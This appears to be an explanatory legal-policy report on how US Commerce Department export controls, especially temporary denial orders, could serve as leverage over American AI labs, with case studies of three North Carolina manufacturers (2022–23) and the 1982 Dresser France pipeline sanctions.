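# Temporary Denial Orders and Export Penalties as Leverage over US AI Companies

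## What export control law lets the Commerce Department do to an American company

Export controls restrict sending goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries, usually for reasons of national security or foreign policy. In the United States, the State Department controls weapons, the Treasury administers embargoes and sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles most of the rest, which includes ordinary civilian goods and "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military applications. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, issues licenses and pursues violators.

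BIS can also remove a single company's export privileges with a denial order, which bars the company from taking part in transactions involving regulated items that leave the United States. A temporary denial order (TDO) does the same before anyone has proved a violation, and BIS can seek to renew it repeatedly. BIS can fine the company for violations as well. Could Commerce use these powers to press an American frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) to halt training inside the United States?

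Commerce has already used export law against an American AI company for a different purpose. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Anthropic described the order as concerning access to finished models. Export law treats training differently because of a few definitions.

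### What the regulations cover

Most of BIS's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes as Commerce's primary authority over dual-use exports. BIS exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These also cover purely civilian items, according to their introduction, which CustomsMobile reproduces.

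BIS has jurisdiction over an item (a commodity, software or technology) if it is "subject to the EAR". *Part 734*, the chapter of the EAR on scope, covers nearly every item physically in the United States and nearly every item of American origin anywhere in the world. It also covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. That share is 25 percent for most destinations, 10 percent for the most restricted ones, and zero for certain products. It also covers some foreign products made with specified American technology, software or equipment, which is how BIS can regulate certain chips from factories in Asia.

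The Export Administration Regulations do not cover unclassified software and technology that the owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. They therefore do not cover a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) once a lab has posted them for anyone to download. Weights that a lab keeps secret are covered if they count as software or technology.

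An item subject to the EAR needs a license only if another part of the regulations requires one. That requirement often comes from the Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 items according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal research memorandum from LawAI. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99. Many of them can be exported without a license, though an item's destination, user or purpose can still trigger a requirement.

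In January 2025 Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress, required licenses to send advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models abroad. The rule added those weights to the technology section of the control list under the number 4E091. In May 2025 the Under Secretary who heads BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, as the law firm Akin reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Despite that title, another law firm, Miller & Chevalier (2026), found that BIS had still not formally rescinded the rule, and the provision on weights remained in BIS's text of August 17, 2026. A lab that sends closed weights abroad is therefore relying partly on an instruction that the same Under Secretary or a successor could withdraw.

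### Four transactions

If a distributor in Texas sells an AI chip to a Texas data center, the chip is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, but the sale needs no export license. BIS defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", and the chip has not left the country. The sale isn't a "transfer (in-country)" either, because that term means a change in an item's end use or end user "within the same foreign country". The seller would still violate Part 764, the enforcement part of the regulations, if it knew that the buyer was about to ship the chip abroad illegally.

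If the distributor ships the same chip to Norway, it is exporting. Whether it needs a license depends on the chip's classification, the destination, the buyer and the use. Under the chip rules that BIS still enforces, the buyer's parent company can matter more than the buyer's location. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that they need a license to ship advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The distributor ordinarily wouldn't need a license to ship to a Norwegian-owned data center.

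The EAR still apply to the chip after it arrives. If the buyer sends it on to Sweden, that is a reexport, the shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. If the buyer sells it to a second operator in Oslo, that is a transfer (in-country), because the end user has changed within Norway.

In the third case, a lab copies model weights from a server in Virginia to its own London office. This is an export even though the weights stay within the company and no money changes hands, because the definition covers transmission out of the country "in any manner". BIS does not treat sending or storing unclassified software or technology as an export if the sender encrypts it end to end, to an approved standard, and does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. But the London office has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and using a key to release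 technology requires the same authorization that an export would. The lab probably needs no license today. Even the unenforced 2025 rule had an exception for closed weights that American-headquartered companies export to countries outside the arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, although BIS attached security conditions to storage abroad.

In the fourth case, the lab shows the weights to an engineer in San Francisco who works on a visa and is not a permanent resident. This can be an export even though nothing leaves the building. Under the EAR, a "deemed export" is the release of technology or source code "(but not object code)" to a foreign person inside the United States. Object code is the compiled form that a machine executes. Inspection, conversation or a written exchange can be a release if it reveals the technology or source code. For individuals,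 BIS defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual", a category that includes refugees. The regulations treat the release as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. One meeting could therefore be an export to both India and Canada if engineers from each country attend, but a release to a permanent resident at the same meeting would not be a deemed export.

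Here too the lab would ordinarily need no license under current enforcement, but the example shows how a new license requirement could apply inside an American office. According to Just Security, the June 2026 order appeared to do this by putting Anthropic's models off limits to foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad. The law is less settled on whether a foreign customer who only sends questions to a model over the internet receives an export at all.

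### What BIS can do, and when it needs a violation

BIS's routine tool is the license requirement, which forbids a specified transaction until BIS approves it. BIS can refuse approval or attach conditions. The requirement can apply even if the company has done nothing wrong. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke any license or license exception.

An "is informed" letter from BIS requires one company to get a license for specified transactions because of the risk of a prohibited use or user. BIS can act quickly because it needs neither a violation nor the public notice and comment that normally precede a rule. LawAI gives the example of the chip designer Nvidia, which received a letter on August 26, 2022 that imposed a license requirement, effective immediately, on certain chips bound for China and Russia. The government does not publish these letters, as Just Security points out, so they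 are hard for outsiders to evaluate. They often come before broader public restrictions.

The Entity List imposes license requirements on anyone who wants to send covered items to a listed party. LawAI cites the December 2022 addition of AI chip businesses that BIS judged to have close ties to organizations supporting the Chinese military. BIS can list a party without proving an export violation if it finds the party's activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests. The list affects American labs mostly through their foreign customers and suppliers.

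Unlike temporary denial orders, civil penalties are meant to punish. BIS can impose one only if it establishes a violation or the company settles. The company is fined for each violation. The fine doesn't by itself take away the right to export, but BIS can make payment a condition of the company's licenses for up to two years.

BIS can issue an ordinary denial order after a violation, a settlement or certain criminal convictions. The order is far more disruptive than a fine. Under BIS's standard terms, the company may not take part "directly or indirectly" in a transaction if the regulated item has left the United States or is going to leave it. The ban covers negotiating, ordering, buying, using, selling, financing and servicing, as well as benefiting "in any way". The terms also bar others from exporting a covered item to the company, helping it acquire one that has been or will be exported,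 or servicing such an item in its possession. Breaking the order is a new violation, and BIS publishes it so that suppliers and banks around the world can read it.

BIS can limit a denial order to particular items, destinations or customers, and it can authorize individual transactions on request. It can also agree to a suspended denial order, which takes effect only if the company breaks the terms of a settlement. BIS's penalty guidelines give examples of what a settlement may require, such as staff training, compliance measures, and internal or independent audits. These are all ways to improve a company's compliance with export law, and the guidelines do not suggest using a settlement to control what a company makes.

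A temporary denial order (TDO) can be as broad as an ordinary denial order, but BIS can issue it on weaker grounds. BIS classes it as a protective measure, separate from its sanctions, and does not have to find that the company has broken the law. Instead, the eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials* requires BIS to show that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation of export law. A belief that the company is about to train a dangerous model does not meet that test. BIS can issue the order without a hearing. The order lasts up to 180 days and can be renewed.

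### Why a halt to training would have to come indirectly

No provision of the EAR requires a license to train a model in the United States. If a lab trains a model in an American data center with staff who are not foreign persons, nothing crosses a border and no foreign person receives technology. BIS expressly lists the transfer of technology or software between two people in the United States who are not foreign persons among the activities that are not exports. LawAI surveyed the existing authorities that might help the government oversee AI and concluded that a comprehensive regime for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

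The same memorandum leaves room for smaller steps, arguing that export controls could in theory impose licensing on some activities related to creating AI. Besides items, the EAR regulate certain activities of Americans "wherever located", including support for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and some foreign military intelligence. "Support" covers any contract, service or employment that a person knows may assist the prohibited use, a definition LawAI describes as extremely broad. It could plainly cover a lab that knowingly trained a model for a foreign weapons program. Ordinary training of a general-purpose model would be much harder to bring under the definition, because BIS would have to connect the work to a particular prohibited use or user.

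The description of denial orders is a second possible basis for cutting a lab off from chips inside the United States, though the rest of the regulation does little to support that reading. BIS provides that an order may restrict a company's exports or its "access" to items subject to the EAR, which include every AI chip in an American data center. Read literally, "access" might cover chips that never leave the country. But the standard terms apply mainly to items "exported or to be exported from the United States", and the regulation describes the non-standard alternative as narrower than the standard order.

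A lab under a denial order could lawfully keep training on its American clusters for as long as the order lasted, so the government could use the order only as leverage. BIS would revoke the lab's export privileges or threaten to. Revocation would deprive the lab of foreign business, the use of some overseas compute (AI chips and data centers that it owns, rents or has contracted for abroad) and the ability to share controlled technology with some of its staff. The government would then have to offer to restore the privileges, or agree not to revoke them, in return for a halt in training. Without such an offer, the lab would have no reason to stop, however much the order hurt it.

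Past uses of export powers can succeed or fail at different things. A denial order requires a company to stop exporting, and the law punishes violations directly. Promises about releases go further. A lab might agree to let the government test a model before foreign customers can use it, or to withhold the model from some of them, and BIS could plausibly seek such terms as license conditions because they concern how a model goes abroad. Export law leaves a lab free to train models, so a lab that agreed to stop training would be giving up that freedom when the domestic market might be most of what it has left. A company that stopped shipping, or delayed a product to get a license, is weak evidence that a lab would agree to stop training.

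## The temporary denial order against three North Carolina manufacturers, 2022 to 2023

On June 7, 2022, BIS suspended the export privileges of three American companies without hearing from them first. Quicksilver Manufacturing, Rapid Cut and US Prototype sold custom-made parts, and all three used the same rented mailbox in Wilmington, North Carolina, as an address. BIS renewed the order in December 2022 and again in June 2023. If the last renewal ran its full term, the companies spent almost eighteen months under the order.

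BIS issues few denial orders of any kind, with 29 in fiscal year 2025 compared with 455 warning letters, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. TDOs against American companies are rare, so the Wilmington case is a useful example.

### The exports to China

In February 2020 an American aerospace and defense company reported one of its suppliers, Quicksilver, to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement. According to the order in the Federal Register (2022), Quicksilver had taken on work for a prototype satellite in July 2017 and received about a dozen technical drawings and computer design files. BIS controlled the drawings for national security reasons and would ordinarily have refused a license to send them to China. A Quicksilver employee had signed a confidentiality agreement with a clause on export law, and the purchase orders barred Quicksilver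 from sending the drawings abroad without the customer's consent and any necessary licenses. The parts arrived in August 2017 with a shipping label and an invoice that listed a Chinese address for Quicksilver, and nobody had applied for an export license.

Rapid Cut faced a similar allegation. In May 2021 another American company hired it to make parts for equipment that supports and tests a rocket on the ground. BIS alleged that the drawings went to China that month, even though the customer had marked every page as export-controlled.

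BIS also cited drawings for submersible vessels, which Quicksilver received in March 2020 from a company with Defense Department contracts. The invoice for that job came from Quicksilver in Zhongshan, China. The drawings fell under the State Department's arms regulations, not the EAR, but BIS used them as evidence of the companies' "clear disregard" for export controls in general.

The allegations are strong, because the customers had warned the companies about export law in writing each time and the paperwork for two of the jobs pointed to China. But the public account comes almost entirely from BIS. WilmingtonBiz (2022) could not reach Quicksilver or Rapid Cut when BIS announced the order, and neither could Reuters in December, according to its report in the legal publication ALB.

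### How an old export can make a new one "imminent"

BIS's Office of Export Enforcement requested the TDO from the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement, a BIS official who decides whether to sign such orders. Matthew Axelrod, who held that post in June 2022, made his decision on BIS's evidence alone.

The eCFR's definition of "imminent" is looser than the everyday one, because a violation can be imminent "either in time or in degree of likelihood". BIS therefore does not need to know when the next violation will happen. It can rely on past conduct that makes future violations likely, by showing that the violation under investigation was "significant, deliberate, covert and/or likely to occur again, rather than technical or negligent".

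The Wilmington order depended on this looser meaning. Thirteen months had passed since the latest export described in the order, and almost five years since the first. BIS did not identify a shipment that was about to leave. Axelrod found that a violation was "imminent in degree of likelihood" and that BIS needed to warn other companies to stop export dealings with the three manufacturers.

BIS also has to explain in a TDO why it is proceeding without a hearing, although it can leave out details to protect national security, business secrets or an investigation. In this order, BIS gave a one-sentence explanation that cited its showing of an imminent violation. Every TDO needs that showing, so citing it explains very little. BIS could have argued in the order that the companies might email more drawings to China if warned, but it did not.

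BIS announced the order in a press release, *Temporary Denial Order Issued for Illegal Export*, that described it as a response to past exports. BIS also counted TDOs among its most significant civil sanctions, as WilmingtonBiz and the law firm Mayer Brown's *BIS Takes Enforcement Action Against US Companies Under Investigation* (2022) reported. The companies could therefore reasonably have experienced the order as a punishment, even though a TDO's purpose is protective.

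The standard for a TDO is generous to BIS, but a company's other conduct matters only if it makes an export violation more likely. BIS would therefore have trouble justifying a TDO against a company with a clean export record, and it would need evidence about an AI lab's exports to get one against the lab.

BIS included US Prototype as a "related person". BIS can extend a TDO to a person or company tied to the main target by ownership, control, a position of responsibility, affiliation or other business connections, if it has reason to believe the extension is necessary to prevent evasion. US Prototype's president was a Quicksilver officer who had been involved in the transactions, and he was also the representative on Rapid Cut's bank account. US Prototype's own bank account listed it as doing business as Rapid Cut.

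A related person has fewer rights than the main target. Under the regulation, it cannot oppose a TDO or its renewal and can only appeal. BIS nevertheless invited US Prototype, along with the other two companies, to oppose renewal. BIS also reserved the power to add more related companies to the order after giving them notice and a chance to respond.

### What the order forbade inside the United States

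The order placed one set of bans on the three companies and another on anyone who might deal with them. "The companies" below includes their successors, agents and employees when they act for the companies.

| Clause | What it forbids | Does it reach activity inside the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| First, A | The companies may not apply for, obtain or use an export license, license exception or export control document | Yes. The paperwork usually happens in an American office |
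| First, B | The companies may not negotiate, buy, sell, store, transport, finance or service items that have been or will be exported | Yes, if the item has that connection to an export |
| First, C | The companies may not benefit from transactions in such items | Yes, on the same condition |
| Second, A | Nobody may export, reexport or transfer (in-country) an item to the companies or on their behalf | Partly. An American freight company may not ship abroad for them, but a delivery to them from another state is not an export |
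| Second, B | Nobody may help the companies acquire an item that has been or will be exported | Yes, if the item has that connection. A loan from an American bank can count |
| Second, C | Nobody may acquire from the companies an item that has been exported | Yes, if the buyer is in the United States, but the item must have left the country |
| Second, D | Nobody may obtain an item from the companies in the United States if they know, or have reason to know, that it will be exported | Yes, expressly |
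| Second, E | Nobody may install, maintain, repair, modify or test the companies' items if those items, or any used in the work, have been or will be exported | Yes, if an item has that connection |

These clauses left the companies free to do purely domestic work. Quicksilver could have bought a milling machine in Ohio, made satellite parts in Wilmington and delivered them to a customer in Virginia, as long as none of the items had been or would be exported. If the customer had reason to know that the parts would be exported, it would have violated the order by accepting them. The order was stricter than the ordinary rule on domestic sales, because the purchase would have been illegal even if the customer had a valid license for the later export.

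Some of the order's wording could reach further. BIS also barred the companies from "any other activity subject to the EAR" without defining the phrase. It most naturally refers to activities that the regulations already restrict, such as support for foreign weapons programs, which would exclude making parts in North Carolina for an American customer. The bans on items already exported might cover an American machine that once left the country and came back. If so, a local technician could not repair it for the companies.

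The order is also unclear on whether it covers deemed exports, such as showing a controlled drawing to a foreign engineer in Wilmington. Most of the order concerns items "exported or to be exported from the United States", and the drawing would not have left the country. BIS could argue that its definition of an export includes such disclosures. The company could reply that this reading makes the words "from the United States" redundant.

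A TDO can also damage domestic business that remains legal. BIS published this order and encouraged the manufacturers' customers to check whether the manufacturers had compromised their designs, according to WilmingtonBiz. Banks and customers who hear this may avoid a company altogether because that is easier than working out which transactions are still allowed.

The ban probably hurt these companies more than it would hurt a manufacturer with its own American factory. In a later filing, they told BIS that Rapid Cut earned commissions by selling a Chinese manufacturer's capacity to customers in North America. Such a business often has to send its customers' drawings to China. A company that makes and sells its products in the United States could continue much of its work under the same order.

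### Two renewals

BIS has to request a renewal at least 20 days before a TDO expires, and the company can object in writing until seven days before expiry, or five days with a good reason. If BIS files on the last permitted day, the company has only 13 days to respond. The company can also demand a hearing, which it could not do before the first order. The Assistant Secretary holds the hearing and ordinarily allows only oral argument and no document requests to BIS.

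The only issue at the hearing is whether the order is still necessary to prevent an imminent violation. A company can help its case by showing that it has stopped the exports or improved its controls. An offer to give up some lawful domestic activity would be irrelevant unless it made an export violation less likely.

The Wilmington companies opposed both renewals in writing, and neither renewal's procedural history includes a hearing. BIS requested the first renewal on November 10, 2022, and Axelrod granted it on December 5. The *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* describes a wider investigation than the original order did. BIS had found more American customers whose designs for firearm components and space equipment had gone to China without licenses, and it suspected numerous other violations between 2017 and 2022. It also alleged that the companies had given customers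 inaccurate information about which items the regulations covered.

The most serious new allegation was that, shortly after the June order, a person in China using a Rapid Cut email address told customers to cancel their Rapid Cut orders and place them with a Chinese company so that the work could go ahead. BIS regarded this as an apparent attempt to get around the TDO. The companies answered that the person worked for the Chinese company, which was a separate business. BIS claimed only that the person "may have violated" the order, and Axelrod did not resolve the dispute. He still found that the companies' violations had been "significant, deliberate and covert" and that further ones were likely.

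BIS requested a second renewal on May 10, 2023. The companies responded on May 26, and Axelrod renewed the order on June 1. According to the Federal Register (2023), BIS was still investigating the emails and had received, as recently as April, new information about unlicensed exports. It did not give dates for those exports, so the new information may have concerned old conduct. BIS also relied on not yet knowing the full extent of the misconduct. This reasoning makes a TDO easier to maintain during a long investigation, since every customer who comes forward can supply a reason to renew it. In the June renewal, Axelrod found that "there remains a concern of imminent violations", which is weaker than the likelihood he had found in December.

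The second renewal was narrower, covering only items on the Commerce Control List and not EAR99 items. BIS itself requested the change, explaining that EAR99 items generally do not need a license for China and had not caused the violations under investigation. For almost a year, then, the TDO had stopped the companies from making many otherwise legal exports that were unrelated to the allegations.

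Because the order is so broad, BIS can offer to narrow it for a company that cooperates. Axelrod justified the narrower order partly by citing the companies' efforts to fix their compliance and their "significant effort" to give a detailed account of past violations. It is not certain that cooperation led to the narrower order, because BIS had proposed the change before the companies sent their last submission. Everything Axelrod credited concerned export compliance, and neither renewal shows BIS asking the companies to change any lawful domestic work.

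The second renewal was due to expire in late November 2023. BIS does not appear to have published another renewal, a settlement or formal charges against the companies. Without those, it is impossible to tell whether BIS was satisfied with the companies' reforms, lost interest or kept investigating after the order lapsed.

### Renewals for up to a year

In August 2023, BIS gave itself the option of renewing a TDO for up to one year at a time. It kept the ordinary renewal of up to 180 days, and the regulation sets no limit on a TDO's total length.

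For the longer renewal, BIS has to show a "pattern of repeated, ongoing and/or continuous apparent violations". BIS explains in the Federal Register's *Revisions of Temporary Denial Order Provisions To Allow for Extended Renewals* (2023) that the pattern must have developed since it issued the TDO. BIS should support the pattern with specific facts about past apparent violations and evidence that more are likely. Its examples include blatant disregard of the regulations and attempts to evade a TDO. BIS mainly had in mind foreign airlines that kept flying in apparent violation of its orders.

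BIS's explanation requires the violations to come after the TDO, but the regulation itself does not. A company with a bad record from before the order might therefore have to rely on the explanation to resist a one-year renewal. BIS also does not have to prove the violations in a separate case, because they need only be "apparent."

The new option came too late for the Wilmington renewals, and BIS probably could not have met the standard there. The emails from China looked like an attempt to evade the order, but the companies disputed who had sent them, and a single episode is weak evidence of a pattern. If a company stopped exporting as soon as it received a TDO, BIS would have even less evidence of a pattern. BIS could still ask for another 180 days, as it did twice in the Wilmington case.

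BIS made the change without inviting public comment, because ECRA exempts such rules from the usual procedure. A future administration could use the same exemption to make TDOs longer or easier to renew, though it would still have to stay within the statute.

### The right to appeal

A company can appeal a TDO at any time to an administrative law judge, who decides disputes within the executive branch. The company files the appeal through the Coast Guard's docketing center, and the order remains in force while the appeal is pending. The company can argue only that the evidence does not support the need for the order. BIS has seven days to reply. The judge normally holds no hearing and has ten working days after the appeal is filed to recommend that the Under Secretary affirm, modify or vacate the order. The Under Secretary then has five working days to decide.

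Under the rules, the whole process takes about three weeks, which is fast enough for a company to challenge a 180-day order well before it expires. But the judge, the only person in the process who works outside the Commerce Department, can only make a recommendation. The head of BIS makes the final decision and can affirm the order if there is "reason to believe" that it is necessary to prevent an imminent violation.

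An appeal can achieve little once an order has expired, as a recent case shows. On August 26, 2022, BIS issued a TDO against Hans De Geetere and his company, both based in Belgium. BIS alleged that he had used false pretenses to acquire, or try to acquire, American items for prohibited users or purposes. BIS let the order expire in February 2023 but later added both to the Entity List. In February 2026 they appealed, citing new evidence from the Belgian government.

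The two decisions appear in the Federal Register's *In the Matter of* notice of May 2026. Judge Timothy Stueve recommended on May 14 that the Under Secretary dismiss the appeal as moot. He reasoned that he could not affirm, modify or vacate an order that no longer existed. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler agreed on May 26. Neither considered whether the Belgian evidence undermined the original order.

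De Geetere waited three years to appeal, so the case is weak evidence of how a prompt challenge would fare. It is more worrying that the appeal took about three and a half months to decide, mostly because the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, had run out of funding. Stueve started the ten-day clock when he received the case on May 6, not when De Geetere filed. If a company had appealed a new 180-day order on its first day and met the same delay, more than half of the order's term would have passed before the company got a decision.

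De Geetere wanted government documents, an investigation into alleged false statements, his legal costs, the removal of his case from public records and a public correction. Stueve also concluded that the regulation would not have allowed him to order any of these, even if the TDO had been in force and BIS had been wrong to issue it. An American company that won its appeal could get its export privileges back, but it would have to seek anything more in federal court.

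## The 1982 pipeline orders against Dresser's French subsidiary

In August 1982 Commerce issued a TDO against Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas that made compressors, the machines that push gas along a pipeline. Commerce wanted to keep the compressors out of a Soviet pipeline to punish Moscow for events in Poland. It was therefore using TDOs for a purpose well beyond export compliance, although it still demanded only that the company not export. The North Carolina manufacturers could obey their TDO by ceasing to export, but the French government had ordered Dresser France to export.

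### From martial law in Poland to a factory in France

In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law and outlawed the trade union Solidarity. President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and barred American companies from selling it equipment for transporting and refining oil and gas. The Soviets were building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and the ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors that European manufacturers needed for the pipeline's compressors, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* records that Commerce Department specialists thought the ban was too narrow to block or delay the pipeline.

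On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to equipment made by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to equipment that other foreign companies made under American licenses. His *Statement on the Extension of United States Sanctions* (1982) described the objective as advancing "reconciliation in Poland". The rules took effect on June 22.

They reached a long way into European industry. In its formal protest, the European Community (1982), the forerunner of the European Union, set out three ways in which they could catch a product based on American technical data:

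- The recipient of the data had given a written assurance that American rules required when the data left the United States.
- A person under American jurisdiction had licensed the data or was receiving royalties for it, no matter when the data had left.
- The recipient had agreed by contract to follow American export rules. The Congressional Research Service traced such clauses back to the early 1950s.

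A European company that Americans owned or controlled needed permission even if it used no American technology at all.

Dresser France was American-owned and used American technology, which it had licensed from its parent in 1976 (Appleton, *Dresser Industries*, 1984). It was due to supply 21 compressors to a Soviet purchasing agency and Creusot-Loire, a French contractor on the pipeline.

### Two governments, two orders

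France announced in July that it "cannot accept" the American measures, according to Past Daily's *France defiant over proposed pipeline*. President François Mitterrand then decided to force Dresser France to ship. French opposition parties objected that this might be illegal and would harm relations with Washington, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* (1982). Dresser said that employees faced civil and criminal penalties if they disobeyed the French order, but that the company would violate the American rules if they obeyed it.

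Dresser Industries and Dresser France sued in Washington on August 23 to block sanctions before Commerce could impose them. A judge denied their request for an emergency order the next day. On August 26, three compressors left for Riga, then a Soviet port, on a Soviet ship. Two hours after it sailed, Commerce asked its Hearing Commissioner, the official who then decided such requests, for a temporary denial order (TDO) against Dresser France. He granted it that day without hearing from the company. The test for a TDO is now whether a violation is imminent, and the 18 compressors still on order would have been strong evidence that one was.

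The order took away all of Dresser France's export privileges and revoked its outstanding American licenses, but did not extend to the parent company in Dallas. It covered any transaction involving goods or technical data exported from the United States, even if unrelated to the pipeline. Commerce surprised observers by also issuing a TDO against Creusot-Loire. Lionel Olmer, a senior Commerce official, accused Creusot-Loire of having "aided, encouraged and abetted" the shipment and did not rule out fines or criminal cases, according to an August 28 report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

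Twelve days later the Hearing Commissioner narrowed the order against Dresser France to goods and technology for exploring, producing, transporting and refining oil and gas. Dresser argued in litigation that it gained almost nothing from the change, because most of its business was in machinery for the energy industry. Neither the court nor Appleton put a figure on the company's losses.

Dresser France also claimed that it already had all the American technology it needed to complete the Soviet contract, though others disputed this. If the company was right, the TDO could not stop it from shipping the remaining compressors. The order could only punish the company for doing so, by cutting off the American supplies it needed for its other customers. Appleton does not record whether the other 18 compressors were delivered.

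Washington could interfere with the work more directly through the parent company. It ordered Dresser Industries to restrict French engineers' access to design data on the company's computer, according to *Electronic Publishing and Information Flows*. Dresser Industries controlled the computer and was plainly within American jurisdiction, so the French government could do much less about this than about a finished machine in a French factory.

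### What the court decided, and what it left open

Dresser asked Commerce to cancel the TDO and requested an immediate hearing, but Commerce did not schedule one. Dresser appealed within the department on September 2, but Commerce had until October 4 to respond, so the company went back to court.

Judge Joyce Hens Green of the US District Court for the District of Columbia denied Dresser relief on September 9 in *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1982). She applied the usual test for an emergency order, which considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, whether the relief would harm others, and where the public interest lies. She found that Dresser had not made a strong showing that it would win. She also could not find that irreparable harm would necessarily follow, because the company could still get a hearing at Commerce. She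 weighed Dresser's interests against the "profound harm" that the United States might suffer if a court interfered with a major foreign policy measure.

Dresser won a faster procedure but no relief from the order itself. Green recognized that a right to a hearing would mean little if the hearing came too late, and she ordered Commerce to hold one by September 17. Dresser could return to court if Commerce missed that date. The Assistant Secretary upheld the narrowed order on November 1, and the court refused a second request for an injunction on November 4, ten weeks after the TDO.

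The court never decided whether Commerce had jurisdiction over Dresser France. The controls rested on the Export Administration Act of 1979, which allowed the president to restrict exports where "necessary to further significantly the foreign policy of the United States". Dresser argued that this power was narrower than the power to protect national security and did not extend to a French company's sales from France. It also objected that the government was applying new rules to old contracts. The government answered that Americans controlled the company and that a license does not transfer ownership of technology. *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1983), a note in the legal literature, points out that a treaty between the United States and France helped Dresser on nationality, because it treated a company formed under French law as French.

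ECRA, the present statute, kept the older act's wording on foreign policy as a ground for export controls. It also kept that act's policy that the government should use controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy, and it left the existing regulations on denial orders in force. A president could therefore still cite foreign policy as a reason for controls like those of 1982.

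The other open question was whether the French order excused the company. Dresser argued that the United States should not punish it for what another government had compelled it to do. Commerce's lawyers replied that Dresser France had encouraged the French government to issue the order and had not shown any attempt to get out of it. They also cited testimony that the head of Dresser's compressor group had the authority to tell the subsidiary which government to obey and chose to disregard the American controls.

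The dispute matters for judging how much pressure a TDO can exert. If Dresser's account was correct, a heavier American penalty would have increased the company's losses without making it able to comply. If the US government's account was correct, the group could have complied but chose to accept the American sanction rather than break its contract and defy the French government. Appleton leans toward the US government's account and suggests that stronger measures against the parent might have made it restrain its subsidiary. But Commerce did not try that, and the controls ended before a court could decide which account was correct.

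### Allied opposition

The European Community had asked Washington on August 12 to withdraw the controls. It argued that the controls violated international law by regulating what European companies did in Europe, and that they forced those companies to carry out American trade policy or lose their American export privileges. It also warned that some companies with no American technology could fail if they lost their pipeline work, and that European businesses would grow wary of American technology if Washington could cancel their contracts at any time.

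The orders against the two French companies did not deter the next shipments. Appleton lists six TDOs, each of which followed a delivery:

| Company | Country | Date of order | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresser France | France | August 26 | Shipped three compressors |
| Creusot-Loire | France | August 26 | Took part in the same shipment |
| Nuovo Pignone | Italy | September 4 | Exported two turbines with General Electric rotors |
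| John Brown Engineering | Britain | September 9 | Exported six turbines with General Electric rotors |
| AEG-Kanis | West Germany | October 5 | Exported two turbines with rotors made under a General Electric license |
| Mannesmann Anlagenbau | West Germany | October 5 | Took part in the AEG-Kanis shipment |

Even full compliance might not have stopped the pipeline. The CIA judged in *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* that the Soviets would most likely get 40 rotors designed by General Electric from another French company, Alsthom-Atlantique. It expected them to have much difficulty only if they had to rely mainly on their own resources. Outside experts expected a delay of months rather than years.

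The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) defended the sanctions and credited Washington with drawing attention to the weakness of the Soviet economy and the danger of European dependence on Soviet energy. Appleton accepts that the controls showed American disapproval but does not think this justified them, since no ally supported the embargo and several openly defied it.

The controls also hurt American companies. Caterpillar lost a contract for 200 pipe-laying machines worth about $100 million, and its Japanese competitor Komatsu took over most of its Soviet business, according to the Multinational Monitor (1987). In 1978 Caterpillar had 85 percent of the Soviet market, and six years later it had only about 15 percent, though the pipeline controls were not the only factor in that period and can explain only part of the decline. General Electric kept its European customers,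 but its Italian and West German licensees looked for other suppliers or decided to develop their own equipment.

Within days of the first orders, the administration was preparing a more limited sanction for the British company John Brown. An official denied that the administration was backing down, according to a September 3 report in Papers Past. By September 10, officials were circulating proposals for an approach to the Europeans. The CIA's *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation* (1982) lists the topics as oil and gas equipment, credit, alternative energy supplies, COCOM (the Western arrangement for coordinating strategic export controls) and reductions in American export controls. So two weeks after the Dresser order, and before issuing the two West German ones, Washington was already considering what it might accept in exchange for easing the controls.

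### The terms of the November settlement

Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13. In a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982), he announced that the allies had agreed not to sign new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. They would also strengthen controls on strategic goods, monitor financial dealings with the Soviet Union and work toward common policies on export credit. Commerce withdrew the December and June rules but kept controls on manufacturing equipment and new technologies.

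These were real concessions if the allies carried them out, but much of the agreement consisted of studies and future work. France announced that it "was not a party to the agreement", according to *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982), a digest of *New York Times* reports. The agreement was also only loosely linked to the lifting of the sanctions. In *Reagan letter to Thatcher* (1982), written to the British prime minister the day before, Reagan described lifting them as a "separate decision", made with the "clear expectation" that the joint work would go ahead quickly.

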